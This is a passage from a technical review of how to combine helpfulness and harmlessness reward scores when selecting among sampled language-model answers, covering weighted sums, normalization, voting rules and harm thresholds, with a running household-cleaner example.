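The algorithm approximates this solution. It samples 16 possible blocks, usually of 16 tokens each, and predicts their values. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them by gradient descent. It then appends the block with the highest weighted value and repeats the process for the next block.

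Despite its name, the method doesn't implement the worst-score rule. Suppose that each block is a complete answer, the value functions are accurate and $\lambda$ is very large. For the six cleaning answers, the opponent chooses $w = 4/7$, and the ideal policy returns B with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7, which averages 6.29 on each score, higher than C's 6. The ideal policy therefore maximizes the worst average score, as in the coin-toss argument. The algorithm picks the answer with the highest weighted sum instead of drawing at random, so it returns B or D and never C.

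Son and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With 16 blocks of 16 tokens to choose from, the worst-case reward was 1.27 with adaptive weights and 1.12 with equal weights. With blocks of 256 tokens, long enough for a complete answer, the figures were 0.80 and 0.71. The adaptive weights helped in both cases, but shortening the blocks helped far more, and selection among complete answers gets only the gain from the weights.

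In one of their examples, the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body. With equal weights, it gave an answer that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With the adaptive weights, its answer scored 1.41 and 1.15.

Son and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to score both qualities. They counted an answer as a win if the lower of its two scores exceeded the lower score of the reference policy's answer. Robust decoding won on 59.1% of prompts, and equal weights won on 57.6%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the two methods differ. Robust decoding took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 second for best-of-N on complete answers.

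Their comparison of rules for complete answers is more relevant to selection. Here the reward models scored the answers directly, and GPT-4o judged the chosen ones by the same win rate:

| Selection rule | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst score | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
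| Helpfulness only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

The worst-score rule optimizes the quantity that the win rate measures, yet it did worse than equal weights at every sample size. Selecting for helpfulness alone did best. Son and colleagues attribute the poor results to overoptimization of the harmlessness model. The worst-score rule relies on that model whenever harmlessness is the lower score, and its ability to return C is of little use if the scores that identify C are wrong.

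The experiments on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, used five objectives. Equal weights reduced safety while improving the other four, whereas robust decoding increased safety. On a third dataset, with up to ten human values as objectives, robust decoding still did better than equal weights, but the worst reward fell for both as the number of objectives grew.

### Objectives as competing paymasters

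*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* adapts a game from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. Each objective $j$ is a player that offers the language model an incentive $y^j$ for every possible next token, up to the limit $w^j q^j$, where $q^j$ is the objective's own reward for that token and $w^j$ is a weight set by the user. The language model then samples tokens in proportion to $\pi_0 \exp(\sum_j y^j/\tau)$, where $\pi_0$ is its original policy and $\tau$ controls how closely it stays to that policy. An objective's payoff rises when the model favours tokens it rewards highly, but falls with the incentives it provides, so it does better when other objectives provide them instead. An algorithm updates each objective's offers in turn until no objective can raise its payoff by changing its own.

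The game still uses a weighted sum. The paper proves that the equilibrium policy maximizes the expected value of $\sum_j w^j q^j$, minus one penalty for moving away from the original policy and another for making any token much less likely than before. Both penalties grow with the number of objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* objects to this game-based approach because "objectives are not agents", and an equilibrium between them need not be the compromise the user wants. The proof gives some assurance that the equilibrium here reflects what the user wants, but only because the formula includes the user's weights.

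In tests on safety-related prompts with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, hypervolume rose to 261, compared with 114 for the best of three earlier methods. The average weighted reward rose from 0.51 to 0.80. The paper calls these gains of more than 200% and 150%, but they are 129% and 55%. With three objectives and a different model, hypervolume rose only from 7.17 to 7.26 and the weighted reward from 0.68 to 0.72. These experiments steer single tokens, so they are weak evidence of how well the rule would rank complete answers.

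### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The main theoretical argument for weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He asked how a society should combine its members' preferences. His theorem also applies to scores if each quality takes the place of a person.

Harsanyi's theorem has two main premises. The first is that the members and the society all rank lotteries by expected utility. This requires, among other things, the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third option into two lotteries must not change which is better. The second is a Pareto condition, under which society is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. When scores take the place of the members' utilities, two lotteries over answers with the same expected helpfulness and the same expected harmlessness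 must be equally good overall. The overall expected utility then depends only on those two averages. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes both the averages and the overall utility in that same proportion, so the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant.

The worst-score rule avoids the conclusion only by violating either expected utility or a Pareto condition, depending on how it scores a random choice between answers. A and E each have a worst score of 2, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 5.5 on both qualities. If the rule takes the worst of these expected scores, it ranks the coin toss above both A and E, which violates expected utility. If it instead averages the worst scores of A and E, the coin toss gets a 2 and ranks below F, which has a worst score of 4, even though the coin toss has higher expected scores than F on both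 qualities. This violates the stronger Pareto condition that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto.

It is doubtful that the theorem applies to reward models. Even when the utilities are people's, Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. One reason for doubt is that a utility function derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. Reward models have a more basic problem. Their annotators compare definite answers, never lotteries, so nothing in Bradley–Terry training makes an even chance of a score of 8 or 4 as good as a certain 6.

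The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when the probabilities are subjective. Two reward models could differ in the probabilities they assume if one learned from annotators who imagined a curious reader and the other from annotators who imagined a malicious one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that other ways of combining preferences may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal.

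### Setting the weights

Weighted sums have practical advantages that don't depend on the theorem. Anyone can read the exchange rate from the weights and check why one candidate beat another. Adjusting the weights only requires reranking the candidates with their stored scores.

But changing the weights may have little effect on the answers. Karmakar and colleagues built a system that writes an answer in steps. At each step, it scores seven candidate continuations for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then combines a weighted sum with a tournament to choose one. Across seven settings of the weights, judged honesty varied only between 0.65 and 0.69, and it was lowest when all the weight was on honesty. The correlation between a quality's weight and its score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant with so few settings. The system chooses partly at random, which may obscure the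 effect of the weights, and seven continuations of the same sentence may not differ much.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and there is no obvious way to find them. An operator who can name a tolerable level of average harm can derive a weight from that limit. One who can only narrow the weight to a range can still rule out some answers. If $w$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, D is chosen at every weight in the range. If it lies between 0.5 and 0.65, either B or D could be chosen. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to people who cannot rank every pair of options, and obtain a set of aggregation rules instead of one.

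The right weights may also differ from prompt to prompt. A question about bleach and a request for a poem hardly call for the same exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, therefore train a small network to predict weights from the prompt. Their training data are answers that annotators preferred. Several reward models score each one, and a softmax function turns its normalized scores into target weights:

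$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

They also prove that, under their assumptions, weights suited to each prompt do better than fixed ones.

The targets are questionable, however, because an answer's high score on a quality doesn't show how much the annotator cared about that quality. If an annotator prefers D among the cleaning answers, whose scores are 5 and 8, the formula with $\tau = 1$ puts a weight of only 0.05 on helpfulness, and the weighted sum selects E, the refusal. If the annotator prefers C, the formula gives equal weights, and the weighted sum selects D.

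## How can scores from different reward models be compared?

Weights determine how many points on one score make up for a point lost on another, so they mean little unless the scores have comparable units. Suppose the helpfulness model multiplied its scores for the six answers about household cleaners by five. It would still rank the answers in the same order, but with equal weights A's total would be 47 and D's would be 33. The operator would then send A, which scores 2 for harmlessness, instead of D, which scores 8.

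### Offset and spread

Reward models can differ in offset, the level their scores center on, and in spread, how much the scores vary. Comparison data don't determine the offset, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* points out that it can differ from prompt to prompt. The offset doesn't affect which candidate a weighted sum chooses, because changing it shifts every candidate's total by the same amount. It can change the choice under other rules. For example, adding 5 to every helpfulness score changes the worst-score rule's choice from C to D, and adding 5 to every harmlessness score changes the product rule's choice from D to B.

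The spread of the scores is less arbitrary. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer, so multiplying a well-fitted model's scores by five would make its predictions wrong. But the spread then reflects how consistently annotators agree, not how much the difference matters. For example, nearly all annotators may prefer an answer without spelling mistakes but disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. Noisy labels and short training also shrink the spread. Some scores, such as checklist results, don't come from comparisons. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators, combines a Bradley–Terry reward with a checklist scored 0 or 1, and reports that weights on the raw scores are extremely hard to tune because the reward with the highest variance dominates.

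A short derivation shows how spread affects the choice. For one prompt, let $m_k$ and $s_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of score $k$ among the candidates, and write candidate $i$'s score as $m_k + s_k z_{ik}$. Its weighted total is

$$\sum_k w_k m_k + \sum_k (w_k s_k)\, z_{ik}.$$

The first sum is the same for every candidate, so only the second affects the ranking. A score's influence is therefore its weight times its standard deviation among the candidates. In the cleaning example, both scores have a standard deviation of 2.36, so equal weights give them equal influence. Multiplying the helpfulness scores by five, with the weights still equal, gives helpfulness five sixths of the influence. This has the same effect as giving the original helpfulness scores a weight of 5/6, and it selects A.

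### Standardizing within the batch

The obvious remedy is to rank the candidates by $\sum_k w_k z_{ik}$, using the standardized scores

$$z_{ik} = \frac{r_k(x,y_i) - m_k}{s_k}.$$

Standardizing each reward model's scores cancels out any shift or stretch of its scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, apply the same idea to training with several rewards. They standardize each reward separately before adding them, which gave better results on tool use, mathematics and coding than standardizing the total. They also found that the model being trained often maximized an easy reward, whatever weights the rewards were given. A selection rule doesn't have this problem because its candidates are already fixed.

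However, standardizing can inflate trivial differences. Suppose three poems score 9, 7 and 4 for helpfulness, and 8.00, 8.03 and 8.04 for harmlessness. The raw sum selects the first poem. After standardization with equal weights, the totals are −0.12, 0.28 and −0.16, so the second poem wins, although it scores two points lower than the first for helpfulness and only 0.03 points higher for harmlessness. With only two candidates, each reward model's standardized scores are +1 and −1 unless its raw scores tie, so whenever the reward models disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the winner.

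Dividing scores by their standard deviation also magnifies noise when the answers are about equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus an error, so most of the variation among such answers' scores is error. In the paper's training experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward, omitting the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. That experiment used one reward, so the division changed how much each prompt counted. When several rewards are used to select an answer, the division instead changes how much each reward counts, but it magnifies errors in the same way.

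*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case, not a typical outcome, from training recommender systems. If only one list in a group matches an item, and only one of 40 people named that item, standardization gives the match as much force as if all 40 had named it.

Standardizing also makes the choice between two answers depend on the other candidates. Suppose the language model generates a seventh cleaning answer that scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Other answers, including C, dominate it, so nobody would send it. But it widens the spread of the harmlessness scores, so each harmlessness point counts for less after standardization. The choice changes from D to B, and the harmlessness score of the answer sent falls from 8 to 4. Discarding dominated candidates before standardizing would prevent this change, but an extra undominated answer can have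 a similar effect.

Min–max scaling, which maps the lowest score in the batch to 0 and the highest to 1, has similar weaknesses. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses it to rank sets of recommendations and combines the scaled scores with a weighted geometric mean. If every candidate has the same score on some objective, that objective has no effect. But scaling stretches even the slightest difference to the full range. The first poem, with the lowest harmlessness score, would get almost zero for harmlessness and lose to the second.

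An operator can avoid these problems by estimating the typical spread of each reward model's scores once, from many prompts, and dividing by that same number for every prompt. Small differences then stay small, and adding the seventh answer doesn't change the other answers' scaled scores. But a fixed number can't correct a model whose spread varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to the answers' quality.

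### Ranks and quantiles

A more thorough remedy discards the scale and keeps only the order. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace an answer's reward with the probability that it outscores a random answer $z$ from the reference policy, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big).$$

An answer's quantile measures how it ranks among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, so an answer with a quantile of 0.9 beats about 90% of them. Any strictly increasing change to the reward model's scale leaves the quantile the same, even if it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Such uneven stretching matters in practice. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 answers to each of ten prompts, the relationship varied from prompt to prompt.

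The operator has to estimate the quantile from samples. With $K$ reference answers, all the estimates for a prompt are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, this guarantees an error of at most 0.14 with 100 answers, the number that Balashankar and colleagues used, but only 0.34 with 16. The candidates can also serve as the reference sample. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that, without ties, an answer's suitably normalized rank in its own batch is an unbiased estimate of its quantile.

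Converting rewards to quantiles helped *RoBoN* (2025) choose among answers from four language models. It converted the rewards separately for each language model's answers. Without the conversion, it did no better than the average of best-of-N with each language model alone. The conversion made scores comparable across language models, not reward models, so the result supports using quantiles in general more than using them to compare reward models.

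The weakness of quantiles is that they ignore how far apart scores are. For continuous scores, the quantiles of the reference policy's answers are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether those answers range from safe to lethal or are all harmless poems. If A's harmlessness score fell from 2 to −100, its rank would not change. Adding the ranks of the three poems gives a three-way tie, although the first is far more helpful and, for practical purposes, just as harmless.

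### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues (2024), keeps the size of differences but measures them from a reference answer. If the reference answer's reward for quality $k$ is $r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)$, the total is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This total is the logarithm of the product of probabilities described earlier, so the answer with the highest total is the one most likely to be good on every quality. Subtracting the reference reward removes the arbitrary offset, even if the offset differs between prompts.

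The logarithm penalizes weak scores heavily and adds little for further gains on strong ones. Raising a score from 4 below the reference to 3 below adds 0.97 to the total, while raising it from 3 above to 4 above adds 0.03.

The probabilistic interpretation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for each quality and that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgments on different qualities are independent. Independence can fail if an annotator misreads the answer and so misjudges both its helpfulness and its harmlessness. The operator has to choose the reference rewards, which take the place of weights. A low reference reward for helpfulness makes it easy for an answer to score well on helpfulness, so harmlessness has more effect on the choice of answer.

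Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum in best-of-N with up to 191 candidates, using small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each reference, they used an estimate of the median reward of the unmodified policy's answers. An answer won if a larger reward model scored it above the median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, but the test favoured it because it is designed to do almost exactly what the test measured. In a separate training experiment on helpfulness, neither subtracting a reference nor applying the log-sigmoid function improved results on its own.

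The transformation doesn't correct differences in spread. It trusts each reward model's gaps to predict the right probabilities, so an overconfident model still has too much influence on weak answers. The table shows how the methods behave on the cleaning answers, with equal weights and with the batch median as the log-sigmoid reference:

| Method | Original scores | Helpfulness × 5 | Helpfulness ÷ 5 | Seventh answer added |
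|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | D | A | E | D |
| Standardized sum | D | D | D | B |
| Sum of ranks | C and D tie | C and D tie | C and D tie | C |
| Log-sigmoid sum | C | C | D | C |

### Normalization in Swiss-Knife

Karmakar and colleagues put standardization at the centre of *Swiss-Knife* (September 2026), their system for building an answer step by step. Each of its three reward models is a small add-on to the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The system standardizes each reward within the batch, adds the results using the user's weights, and compares the continuations in pairs. If continuation $i$ has a combined score $\mu_i$ and uncertainty $\sigma_i$, its rating has the form

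$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} g\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)}\right),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function with $g(-u)=-g(u)$, and $s$ grows with both uncertainties. A large lead counts for less when the scores are uncertain. Karmakar and colleagues present a theorem that six conditions, such as ignoring a constant added to every score, allow only rules of this form. Their supplement concedes that the proof needs a further assumption about how the uncertainties enter.

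The pairwise form adds less than it seems to. If all the uncertainties are equal, a continuation with a higher combined score always gets a higher rating, so the ranking is the same as for the weighted sum. By a second theorem, small errors in the scores change the selection probabilities only gradually, whereas they can reverse the choice if the highest score always wins. But this stability comes from drawing the winner at random. The proof's bound implies the same kind of stability for a random draw based directly on the combined scores, and the guarantee disappears as the draw becomes deterministic.

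Their third theorem includes the rule derived above, that a raw score's influence is its weight times its standard deviation. It also shows that standardizing the scores makes each score's influence equal to its weight, but doesn't change which candidates some choice of weights can select. So even after standardization, no choice of weights can select an answer in a dent, like C.

To test the value of normalization, Karmakar and colleagues switched it off and compared 420 pairs of answers, covering 60 prompts at seven settings of the weights. A language model judged the answers on scales from 0 to 1:

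| Judged quality | With normalization | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.792 | 0.596 |
| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.741 | 0.524 |

The median standard deviations of the raw rewards were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With a nominal third of the weight each, honesty's predicted share of the influence, calculated from these spreads, is only 8.9%. Honesty fell most, which fits the theorem.

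But unequal spreads can't explain most of the damage. Three of the seven settings put all the weight on one reward, so no other reward could outweigh it. The harmonic mean still fell by about 0.20 on average in those settings, compared with 0.22 in the four mixed ones, although these averages compare 120 prompts with normalization to 60 without. A more likely cause is that the experiment removed normalization everywhere at once. The system draws the winner using both the tournament ratings and the combined rewards. These two terms were about the same size with normalization, but the tournament term was typically 524 times larger without it. Half of each tournament comparison measured fluency, which would have far outweighed the tiny raw rewards.

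The experiment therefore shows that this system needs normalization, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from balancing the reward models. The judges also all came from the Qwen2.5 family, as did the language models that wrote and scored the answers.

### Reward models as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of many voters, and its methods can be used to select an answer if each reward model counts as a voter. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to choose among rules for allocating scarce health-care resources. Each request, such as giving priority to older people, is treated as a voter that scores the rules, and the user picks the rule with the highest sum, product or minimum of scores. Unlike voting by rank, these methods still require comparable scores.

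In a Borda count, each reward model gives a candidate one point for every other candidate that it ranks lower. Candidates C and D get 6 points each in total, A, B and E get 5 each, and F gets 3. This is equivalent to adding the ranks, so adding quantiles estimated from the batch is equivalent to a Borda count.

Near-copies of an answer can change the result of the count. If the language model generates a slightly worse version of C, C gains a point from each reward model and beats D by 8 to 7. A slightly worse version of D would make D win instead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that language models naturally generate such near-copies, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. They also explain that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method on the votes of annotators who disagree learns a Borda ranking, if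 the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. So each reward model's ranking may already be the result of a vote among annotators.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. With two reward models, a majority means both of them, so the winner must be the answer that both score highest. With three, there may be no winner. For example, if the models rank answers P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ, then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one.

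Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda count may not choose it. Suppose three of five reward models rank the answers P, Q, R and the other two rank them Q, R, P. P beats both others by three votes to two, but Q gets 7 Borda points and P gets 6. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the Condorcet requirement for whole rankings. The Borda count fails this requirement but satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning that it ranks one answer above another whenever every voter does.

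With reward models, equal votes can also count nearly the same judgment twice. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness scores can be almost perfectly correlated, so giving each a vote lets the two together outvote harmlessness.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that these difficulties have no complete solution. With at least three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

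- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter always determines the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Borda count fails the third, as the near-copies show. Always following the harmlessness model fails the fourth. An operator needs only a winner, not a full ranking, but the problem remains if the choices must follow a consistent ranking as candidates are added or removed.

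The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores, because the sum uses the size of the differences between scores. B and D keep the same order whatever other candidates the language model generates, and neither reward model always decides the order. However, the operator must be able to compare a difference on one score with a difference on the other. The offsets don't matter, because they cancel in the difference between two candidates' totals.

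Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion holds even with numerical scores if shifting or stretching each voter's scores separately must leave the result unchanged. Standardizing within the batch has this property, so it must violate one of Arrow's other conditions. It violates the third, which is why adding a seventh answer that nobody would send could change the choice from D to B.

Dividing by fixed spreads avoids this, but the operator still has to decide how much helpfulness a typical difference in harmlessness is worth. Separate comparisons for each quality can't be used to decide this, because no annotator weighed one quality against the other. Overall preferences could be, but Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed least on those.

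## What changes when harmlessness becomes a limit?

An operator can decide how much harm to tolerate and choose the most helpful answer within that limit, instead of weighing helpfulness against harmlessness. A pass mark sets a minimum harmlessness score for every answer, so users never see an answer that scores below it. An average limit applies to expected harm over many answers, so one answer may exceed it if others stay well below. The two limits need different selection rules and protect individual users to very different degrees.

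### A pass mark for every answer

The algorithm discards every candidate whose harmlessness score $h$ is below the mark $m$, then returns the most helpful of the rest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i:\; h(x,y_i)\,\ge\, m} r(x,y_i).$$

For the six answers about household cleaners, the choice depends on the mark as follows:

| Pass mark for harmlessness | Choice | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | A | 9, 2 |
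| Above 2, up to 4 | B | 8, 4 |
| Above 4, up to 6 | C | 6, 6 |
| Above 6, up to 8 | D | 5, 8 |
| Above 8, up to 9 | E | 2, 9 |
| Above 9 | None | |

The list includes C, which no weighted sum can select. With two scores, each undominated candidate has a pass mark that selects it. The candidate's own harmlessness score works, because every more helpful candidate is less harmless and so fails. If two passing candidates tie on helpfulness, the operator should take the more harmless one, since the other is dominated.

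When harmlessness is a limit, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores don't need a common unit. Multiplying the helpfulness scores by five doesn't change which answer is chosen, and neither does adding another answer that nobody would send. But a harmlessness score must mean the same thing for every prompt. The offset of a Bradley–Terry score can vary between prompts, so a 6 for a poem and a 6 for an answer about bleach may represent different levels of harm.

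The rule also treats a harmlessness score 0.01 below the minimum the same as one 5 below it, and harmlessness above the minimum doesn't improve an answer's ranking. With a minimum of 4, B would still beat C if B's helpfulness were 6.1 instead of 8.

### When nothing passes

If every candidate fails, the operator can refuse, sample again or return the safest candidate. Only refusing is sure to stay within the limit, provided the refusal itself is harmless. The refusal can be more than a bare "no", as E shows. Rho and Lee suggest handing the conversation to a human agent.

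Sampling again helps when passing answers are uncommon, but the operator needs a fallback for prompts where the language model almost never produces one. Returning the safest candidate guarantees the user an answer, but it means abandoning the limit on the prompts where the language model does worst.

### Where to set the mark

A cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels, like that of Dai and colleagues, has an obvious limit at zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this limit is unreliable because the model also learns from comparisons. If annotators repeatedly judge one safe answer more harmful than another, the comparisons can raise its cost above zero. In their example, the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, and the other safe answer reaches +0.1 once there are about twice as many comparisons as labels.

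The example doesn't match the training loss it is used to criticize. That loss includes a label term for each answer in every comparison, so the second answer has as many label terms as comparisons. When the two counts are equal, its cost settles at −0.45, which is still in the safe range.

Pandit and colleagues collected the answers that Dai and colleagues' language model gave to 1,000 prompts. Dai and colleagues' cost model marked 94 answers as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 86. Pandit and colleagues' classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, marked 786 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 714. About 91% of the answers that each passed were therefore safe, but the cost model rejected at least 628 safe answers. The prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own test set, which may favour their classifier. Even so, an operator should check on local data that a cost model's zero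 separates safe answers from unsafe ones before using it as a pass mark.

One way to check the limit is to label answers across the range of scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) did this for answers to safety-related prompts from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. A reward model gave the answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins, put 20 answers in each, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless.

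This calibration is rough. Two bins lie above −12, so the figure is based on about 40 answers, and 36 harmless answers out of 40 would be compatible with a true share from 76% to 97%. Filling every bin equally also changes the mix of answers. If most answers in actual use score just above −12, a larger share of those that pass could be harmful.

Statistical risk control gives a firmer result. The operator fixes the number of samples and the mark, runs the whole selection rule on new prompts, and has people label the answers it would send. If more than 1% of such answers were harmful, the chance of finding none among 299 would be below 5%, so 299 harmless answers show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. If one of the labelled answers is harmful, the operator needs 473 in total. An operator who tests ten marks and keeps the best needs 528 harmless answers for each mark under the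 simplest correction for multiple tests. Testing the marks from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first mark that fails, avoids this correction.

Conformal methods, which use only the ranks of the scores, need harmful examples instead. Suppose the operator collects 99 harmful answers and sets the passing mark above all their scores. A new harmful answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of passing. This limit applies to one randomly drawn answer, but a rule that searches many candidates gives harmful ones more chances to pass, which is a reason to test the whole rule.

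Both methods assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. This assumption fails when users look for prompts that make the reward model score harmful answers as harmless. Every answer's score must reach the pass mark, but the statistical guarantee only bounds the average, across many prompts, of the share of answers that are actually harmful.

### Training with a "reject all" option

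Rho and Lee build the mark into the reward model. Annotators see several answers and can choose one or reject them all. The model fixes the value of rejecting at zero, so the probability of choosing answer $y_i$ out of $J$ is

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the term for rejecting. If annotators see only one answer, they accept it with probability $\sigma(R)$, so a score of 0 means that half would accept it. The score also has no arbitrary offset, because it measures each answer against what annotators tolerate for that prompt. To get a pass mark for harm, the operator would have to ask annotators to reject answers only for being harmful. Otherwise, the score would also reflect dullness and mistakes.

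Duplicating data can easily shift the zero point. If annotators reject everything in 20% of cases, a developer might duplicate those cases until they make up half the data. Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias implies that every score would fall by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Answers that 80% of annotators would accept would then score 0 and barely pass.

Rho and Lee also raise the mark as the number of samples grows, to offset the extra chances for an overrated answer to pass. Let $F$ be the distribution of scores on prompts for which the language model rarely produces an acceptable answer. The mark $\tau_N$ for $N$ samples solves

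$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0),$$

so that the best of $N$ answers passes on these prompts no more often than a single answer would with a mark of 0. In their experiment, the mark rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. On 1,000 prompts, best-of-32 with a mark of 0 approved 210 unacceptable answers. Sampling up to two batches of 16, and stopping once an answer passed the raised mark, cut this to 63. The average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

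However, the experiment tested the method on film reviews rather than on harm. A very small language model wrote the reviews, and a sentiment classifier took the place of the annotators, treating positive reviews as acceptable. The experiment shows that the method can work when the training data follow the assumed choice model, but human judgments of harm may not follow that model.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

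Pandit and colleagues replace the filter with a penalty that applies only above the limit. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost and $d$ the highest acceptable cost. Their rule for choosing among samples returns the candidate with the highest

$$u(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \max\{c(x,y)-d,\ 0\}.$$

For the six cleaning answers, let the harm score be 10 minus the harmlessness score, and set the limit at 4, which matches a pass mark of 6 for harmlessness. A exceeds the limit by 4 and B by 2, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ per point over the limit, their totals are $9-4\lambda$ and $8-2\lambda$. C's total is 6 at every $\lambda$. The rule picks A when $\lambda$ is below ½, B when it is between ½ and 1, and C when it is above 1. A penalty above 1 therefore gives the same choice as the pass mark.

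If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ guarantees that the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. A candidate within the limit has a total of at least $-R$, while one that exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ has a total below $R-\lambda\varepsilon$. The second can't be chosen if $\lambda \ge 2R/\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues give the condition as $\lambda \ge R/\varepsilon$, which is enough only when rewards are never negative.

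This guarantee covers each answer separately. Their training method penalizes the average cost, so its guarantee covers only the average. They report that with ten samples, over 90% of the selected answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

Unlike a filter, the penalty allows a candidate to exceed the limit slightly, and there is always an answer to return. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the choice depends on both the excess and helpfulness, and a very large $\lambda$ selects the safest candidate. An operator who wants a refusal in that case has to add one to the candidates or check the winner against the limit.

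### An average limit and its price

A limit on average harmlessness lets safer answers offset more harmful ones. For example, requiring an average of at least 6 permits the earlier coin toss between B and D, although B alone scores below 6. The average can also combine answers to very different prompts. If 99 harmless poems each have a cost of −5 and one dangerous answer has a cost of 95, the average cost is −4.

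Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to turn such a limit into a score for ranking candidates. They start from the training objective of Safe RLHF but leave the language model's weights fixed. The ideal policy $\pi$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\, c(x,y) \le \tau.$$

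Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\tau$ is the limit on average cost.

The next step replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost above it:

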